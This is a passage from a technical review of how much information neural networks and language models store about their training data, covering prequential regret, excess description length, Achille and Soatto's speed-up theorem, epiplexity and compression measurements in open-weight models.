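where p is the true distribution of the labels and q gives the probabilities used by the prequential code. The regret is therefore an upper limit on what the weights reveal about the labels. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew the images, the weights and how the algorithm responds to every possible set of labels. By Bayes' rule, the information in the weights about a particular set of labels is log(p(y|x,w)/p(y|x)). The assumption allows us to replace p(y|x,w) with the network's own probability, and the inequality follows.

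Nobody can check this assumption for a real network, and Yang and colleagues expect it to fail if the network underfits or memorises strongly. A similar bound holds without it. The weights can't contain more information about the labels than the labels' entropy, and no code for the labels is shorter on average than that entropy, so the information is at most the full prequential length. For a network that fits almost every label, the final loss is close to zero and the regret nearly equals this length. The theorem therefore adds little to the simpler bound in the case Yang and colleagues designed it for.

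Their guarantees on test error are weaker still. The code for the weights depends on which images were in the training set, so the proof must also count the bits needed to describe how a larger pool was split into training and test examples. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, this takes about 39,000 bits. All splits are equally likely, including the worst one, which puts as many errors as possible in the test set. The proof divides its allowed probability of failure among all the splits, so it can never rule out the worst one. The limit on test error is therefore always 100%, even if the regret is zero.

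The experiments look much stronger. Across 540 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight decay and dropout, regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in errors. An estimate of the mutual information between the weights and the training set correlated at 0.25 and 0.08 respectively. Regret's correlation with the gap was again high in a smaller test of 99 networks on CIFAR-100. Three of these networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on an amount of information, and all three had failed to fit their training data.

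We should expect the regret to correlate highly with the generalisation gap. The prequential length adds up the network's losses on examples it hasn't yet trained on, and the regret subtracts its final loss on the same examples after training. Divided by the number of examples, the regret is close to the average generalisation gap over the course of training. This makes it a convenient estimate of the gap when there is no separate test set, but the correlation gives little evidence that low information causes the gap to be small.

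### Separating learned patterns from memorised labels

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract a different loss. Their excess description length is

prequential length − n × (final network's average loss on new examples).

Regret measures all the information the network absorbed from its labels, including what it memorised, while excess description length is meant to measure only the information that helps with new examples. The table illustrates the difference for 50,000 labels in ten classes. The figures for real labels are based on Blier and Ollivier's prequential length and on assumed final losses of 0.02 bits per training example and 0.35 bits per new example. For random labels, the assumption is that the network starts by guessing, ends up memorising every label with 99% confidence, and is equally confident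 about new images.

| | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential length | 45,300 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Regret | 44,300 bits | 165,000 bits |
| Excess description length | 27,800 bits | −275,000 bits |

Donoway and colleagues say that random labels should give an excess description length of about zero, because they contain no pattern that helps predict new examples. This holds if the final network still guesses evenly among the classes on new images. A network that has memorised its labels usually makes confident wrong predictions instead, which have a much higher loss than even guesses, so the value can be very negative. Their proof that the quantity is non-negative on average assumes that no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. They acknowledge that memorising can violate this condition, and interpret a negative value as a sign that training has made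 the network's predictions worse.

Simple models help clarify what bits of excess description length measure. A single yes-or-no label can settle which of a million possible rules is correct, and so remove about 20 bits of uncertainty, but it adds at most one bit to the excess description length. Similarly, when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a particular task), a few examples may be enough to select which of its existing abilities it uses, so a large improvement can require very little new information. Conversely, a rule that saves one bit on each input it applies to, but applies to only 1% of inputs, improves the average loss by just 0.01 bits, however much information the model had to store to learn it.

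Excess description length can't guarantee accuracy, because calculating it requires the loss on new examples. It also depends on the training algorithm. Two procedures that produce equally good networks can have different values if one learns faster, so the number describes the whole training run and not just the final weights.

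## Whether language models should store less information or more

Most guarantees on test error assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. But people also give language models problems unlike anything in the training text, such as a new theorem to prove or a program to write. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) argue that a model that reasons about such problems should keep as much information about its training data as it can, because facts that didn't matter in training may be useful later. Their earlier advice was the opposite, and they still think that a classifier should keep little information about its training set.

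They base this on the difference between inductive inference, which applies a rule fixed during training, and transductive inference, which reasons about each case from scratch using all available data. In his earlier essay, Soatto compares the two to students taking an exam, where the inductive student studies the textbook and does the practice problems beforehand, while the transductive student arrives without having studied and searches the textbook for an answer to each question. He adds that the two kinds of inference coincide when all the data are independent draws from one distribution.

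### Why a solver with a verifier needs no learning

A verifier checks whether a proposed answer is correct, as unit tests do for a program and a proof checker does for a proof. A solver with a verifier can try all possible answers in order of length until one passes. If a correct answer exists, the solver will eventually find it without having learned anything. But an answer of 100 bits could take 2^100 checks, or about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

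In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general problem-solving method that is slower than any specialised one by at most a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. If some program of ℓ bits solves a problem in T steps, Levin's method takes at most about 2^ℓ·T steps. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but for a program of 1,000 bits it is about 10^301. Ray Solomonoff pointed out in the 1980s that experience could reduce this factor. A solver can give a short code to a subroutine it has often used, which shortens every program containing that subroutine.

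Achille and Soatto extend this theory to language models. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer, and picks each token partly at random. To measure how long such a model needs, they define the proper time of a chain h as

τ = T/p,

where T is the length of the chain and p is the probability that the model writes it. Suppose a model has to find a 20-bit password. Trying every password takes about a million steps. If the model instead guesses the first ten bits and tries all 1,024 endings, a successful run takes only 1,024 steps, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds. The proper time is about a million steps either way.

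A search that divides its effort among many unfinished chains is certain to find the solution within 2τ steps. Sampling one chain at a time and waiting for it to finish has no such guarantee, since some chains may never end.

The theory covers only problems with a verifier, a restriction Achille and Soatto call "admittedly narrow". In most real problems, a model must learn from data what counts as a good answer as well as find one, and mistakes in that learning are ordinary generalisation errors. Achille and Soatto don't analyse problems that require both.

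### How ten bits can save a thousandfold

A chain with probability p has a code length of ℓ(h) = log₂(1/p) bits, so its proper time is 2^ℓ(h)·T. Training on data D changes the probability of the chain and so its code length, which becomes ℓ(h|D). Dividing the old proper time by the new one gives

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D) = I(h:D).

I(h:D) is the algorithmic information that the solution shares with the data, which is the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. The equation uses the model's own code lengths. Replacing these with Kolmogorov complexities gives an ideal but uncomputable version. Achille and Soatto note that proving the theorem takes only simple algebra once proper time is defined, and that the theorem applies to prompts as well as training data.

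A hint in a prompt can shorten the search for a solution. Suppose the correct chain has 1,000 steps and a probability of 2^(−30), so its proper time is 1,000 × 2^30, or about 1.07 trillion steps. A hint that identifies the right technique among 1,024 equally likely ones provides ten bits. It raises the probability to 2^(−20) and cuts the proper time by a factor of 1,024, to about 1.05 billion steps. A search that would have taken ten hours would then take about 35 seconds. If the prompt described the whole solution, only the 1,000 steps needed to carry it out would remain.

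Information can also mislead. A bad hint that lowered the probability to 2^(−40) would make the search 1,024 times slower. The solver can limit the slowdown to about a factor of two by spending half its time searching without the hint. A classifier that has memorised noise may give wrong answers that nobody notices, but with a verifier the same mistake only makes the search longer.

### Why the source must be complex

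If the training solutions and the new solution are independent draws from a source q, the training data can help only by providing information about q. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most K(q), the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex, contrary to the usual view that simplicity makes learning easier.

This limit applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, so a source with a 50-bit description still allows a speed-up of up to 2^50, or about 10^15. The theorem implies that for a simple source, more data eventually stops helping, but by then learning may already have saved an enormous amount of time.

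Achille and Soatto explain why language models keep improving with more data by assuming that there is no limit to what can be learned from text. They rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical rule that two successive blocks of n tokens share information in proportion to n^β, with β about 0.8 for natural language. They illustrate it with an endless list of random yes-or-no facts, some mentioned often and most very rarely. Each fact takes one bit to describe when it first appears and none afterwards, so remembering a fact after seeing it once is useful, as in Feldman's long-tail argument.

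They extend the law to blocks of different lengths and derive a formula for a chain of T tokens after training on n tokens. Leaving out constants, it is

log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − βT/n^(1−β).

For a chain of 10,000 tokens and β = 0.8, the first term, which is the maximum speed-up on the logarithmic scale, is 1,585 bits. Getting within 10% of this maximum takes about 330 million training tokens, and getting within one bit would take about 3 × 10^19, far more text than any developer has. Achille and Soatto estimate that about 100,000 tokens are enough for chains of this length, but they use an exponent of 1.25 where their formula gives 5. With 100,000 tokens, the formula gives only about half the maximum. They warn that their estimate is much too low for a model trained from scratch, partly because a model usually has to see a fact several times to learn it.

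In this theory, the number of weights matters because it limits how many facts a model can store. At β = 0.8, halving the shortfall from the maximum takes 32 times as much data and 16 times as much memory.

### Whether the two goals conflict

Achille and Soatto summarise the reversal as minimising I(w;D) for induction and maximising I(h:D) for transduction. The first quantity measures all the information the weights contain about the training set, while the second measures only the information that helps find a particular solution. If the solver can use the training data only through its weights, it can't gain more bits from the data than the weights hold, so a speed-up of 2^k requires at least k bits in the weights.

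Extra bits in the weights don't necessarily make a model faster at solving problems. Memorising 50,000 random labels adds about 166,000 bits to I(w;D), the information the weights hold about the training data, but it adds nothing to I(h:D), the information the training data shares with a proof or program h. If a penalty on information in the weights removed those labels, the model would solve problems just as fast.

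Storing some information can both shorten the total description of the training solutions and make later solutions faster to find. Suppose a routine takes 1,000 bits to describe and appears in two training solutions. Writing it out twice takes 2,000 bits, while storing it once and using a 10-bit name for it each time takes 1,020. The minimum description length principle therefore favours storing it, and a later solution that uses the routine becomes 990 bits shorter and much faster to find.

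The goals do conflict when nobody can predict which facts future problems will need. As with Feldman's rare labels, a penalty on information can discourage storing a fact that appeared only once in training, even if a later proof depends on it. Whether the fact is worth keeping depends on future problems, and we can't use the theorem to decide, because I(h:D) also depends on the problem.

Storing less information can conflict with acting quickly, because a short description may be slow to use. Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that could in principle calculate how a feather falls from the laws of physics. The laws are a shorter description than a list of remembered cases, but the animal may survive only by remembering the cases and reacting quickly. Similarly, a model could store a circuit that performs a long calculation in one step. The speed-up theorem doesn't count the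 benefit of shortening a chain in this way, since it compares the time needed to find the same chain before and after learning.

Soatto's *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time* describes the goal as maximising the information that a model retains from past data. The theorem supports the narrower goal of retaining information that solutions to future problems will share.

### When unlimited compute removes the need to learn

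If a search takes τ steps without learning and the solver has a budget of B steps, the solver needs log₂(τ/B) bits of useful information to finish in time. For a problem that takes 2^40 steps without learning, it needs 20 bits with a budget of 2^20 steps, 10 bits with a budget of 2^30, and none with a budget of 2^40.

Achille and Soatto warn that training that rewards only correct answers, however long they take, could therefore stop encouraging a model to learn. They call a model that succeeds by brute force a savant. A chess program with unlimited time could find the best move by searching every possible game, so it would not need to learn anything about chess. They propose subtracting a penalty proportional to log τ from the reward. Soatto also wants models to learn how much one more step of reasoning is likely to be worth, so that users can choose how heavily to penalize time.

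Soatto claims that models are already becoming less insightful as they grow. The paper doesn't provide experimental evidence for this, and its graph of stored information falling with scale is only an illustration. For hard problems, the fall would be very slow. If a search takes 2^1,000 steps without learning, a model limited to about a trillion steps must learn 960 bits, and one allowed 1,024 times as many steps must still learn 950. Developers also pay for every step, and Soatto acknowledges that current training already penalizes time to some extent. Pretraining scores a model on a single pass through the network, and examples of human reasoning tend to be short because they are expensive to produce.

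His essay also differs from the paper in assuming that people can solve most tasks by combining a finite but unknown collection of methods. If so, the source has limited complexity, and the speed-up from more data must eventually level off, which it does not do under the extended form of Hilberg's law.

### Occam's razor within the prompt

A model that stores a lot of information in its weights can still be biased towards simple explanations of its prompt. During in-context learning, a model infers a rule from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that the next-token loss used to train such models is equivalent to a prequential code length. They argue that minimising this loss minimises both the errors on the examples and the complexity of the inferred rule.

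To see why in a simplified case, suppose that each prompt contains labelled examples of one rule, and that the model averages the predictions of many possible rules, much as Feder and colleagues' learner averages over settings of the weights. If the correct rule starts with a 2^(−L) share of the average, which corresponds to a code of L bits, then by the same argument the model's total loss over the prompt is at most L bits more than if it had used that rule from the start. If several rules fit the examples equally well, the one with the shortest code has the most influence on the prediction.

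Storing more information in a language model's weights can simplify the hypotheses it has to learn from a prompt, because the weights can give useful rules short codes. For example, storing 1,000 unrelated rules of 500 bits each takes about 500,000 bits, but a prompt then needs to supply only about 10 bits to pick one out. A model that had stored none of them might need 500 bits from the prompt to learn the same rule.

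Achille and Soatto's solver also follows Occam's razor in this sense. Among chains of the same length, it reaches those with shorter codes first, and training shortens the codes of useful chains so the solver finds them sooner. Their reversal applies only to what the weights should retain from the data.

In both theories, simplicity depends on what the model has learned, so a rule that was rare in training may have a long code even if people find it simple. Elmoznino and colleagues' result describes what the training objective rewards, which a trained transformer may not fully achieve. They use the theory to identify shortcomings in current methods of in-context learning.

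### What a learner with limited compute can extract

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which can make it a poor measure of what a network has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so a short program could reproduce what AlphaZero learned if it had unlimited time to run. AlphaZero's large network therefore contains very little information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

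The example also shows a weakness in the limit K(q). In the ideal version of the theory, AlphaZero's games give a solver that already knows the rules little new information about a good move, because the games come from a source that is simple given the rules. In practice, learning from the games saves an enormous amount of search.

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information for a learner with limited compute. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

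|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program. Epiplexity measures the structure that the learner can extract. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with that program, and it measures what still looks random to the learner.

For example, a secure random-number generator might turn a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output, whose Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. Without the seed, a learner with limited compute can't tell the output from coin flips, so it faces nearly a million bits of apparent randomness and finds almost no structure. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph similarly leaves a model with little to learn except noise.

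This definition suggests another way to reconcile storing less with storing more. The minimum description length principle applies Occam's razor by preferring the shortest adequate description of a given dataset. Developers can choose datasets that contain so much structure that even this description is long. The model then stores more information, although the preference for short descriptions hasn't been relaxed.

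Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the area between a network's learning curve and its final loss, which is essentially the regret that Yang and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that their argument for separating structure from noise this way is heuristic. A more rigorous code, based on the differences between a teacher and a student network, usually gives smaller values but often ranks datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates track performance on tasks outside the training distribution, and they use them to explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on a particular task, because the task may need different structure.

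### Compression in 75 open-weight models

Researchers at Cohere and Princeton University made the broadest measurements of compression in language models (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026, *Learning is Forgetting*). They studied models whose weights are public, but they measured information in the activations the models produce while reading text, not how much the weights reveal about the training set.

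Conklin and colleagues ran each model on 10,000 samples of web text and estimated two quantities. Complexity is the information that the activations contain about the input, and expressivity is the information they contain about the text that follows. In the simplest version, the input is the current token. An ideal compression keeps only the part of the input that helps with prediction, so they score a model's compression by dividing expressivity by complexity, and a score near 1 is close to optimal.

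Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, reports Conklin's example of someone learning to make an omelette. A learner who remembers that the bowl was red and the eggs were whisked with a fork may fail to recognise an omelette made with other equipment, but one who remembers only "eggs in a pan" has forgotten too much.

In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2, complexity and expressivity both rose early in training, then complexity fell while expressivity stayed roughly level. A 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path, but a 1-billion-parameter version moved slowly away from optimal compression late in training. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed better after training on about 7.5% as much text. Small models may compress poorly mainly when they are trained on too much data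 for their size.

At the end of training, all 75 models lay fairly close to the line where expressivity equals complexity. For 47 of them, Conklin and colleagues compared the measurements with average scores on six benchmarks.

| Measurement in the activations | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity (information about the current token) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity (information about the next token) | 0.08 |
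| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Models that kept less information about the current token did better, but so did models that devoted a larger share of their information to the preceding words. Information about human preferences correlated most strongly with performance. The kind of information therefore seems to matter more than the total amount. The compression score barely correlated (0.07) with how well models followed precise instructions.

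A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in rank, and models from the same family aren't independent pieces of evidence. The estimates use the directions of the activations but ignore their lengths, and Conklin and colleagues don't claim to recover the true entropy. The line of optimal compression is an approximation, because the exact limit is too hard to compute for models with large vocabularies. Conklin and colleagues also cite earlier work on smaller networks, where compression sometimes depended on the type of unit and some networks generalised without compressing.

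We can't determine from these results whether the weights should store less information or more. A model could use many facts stored in its weights to work out which parts of a sentence matter, and discard the rest from its activations. It would score well on compression while holding a great deal of information about its training data.
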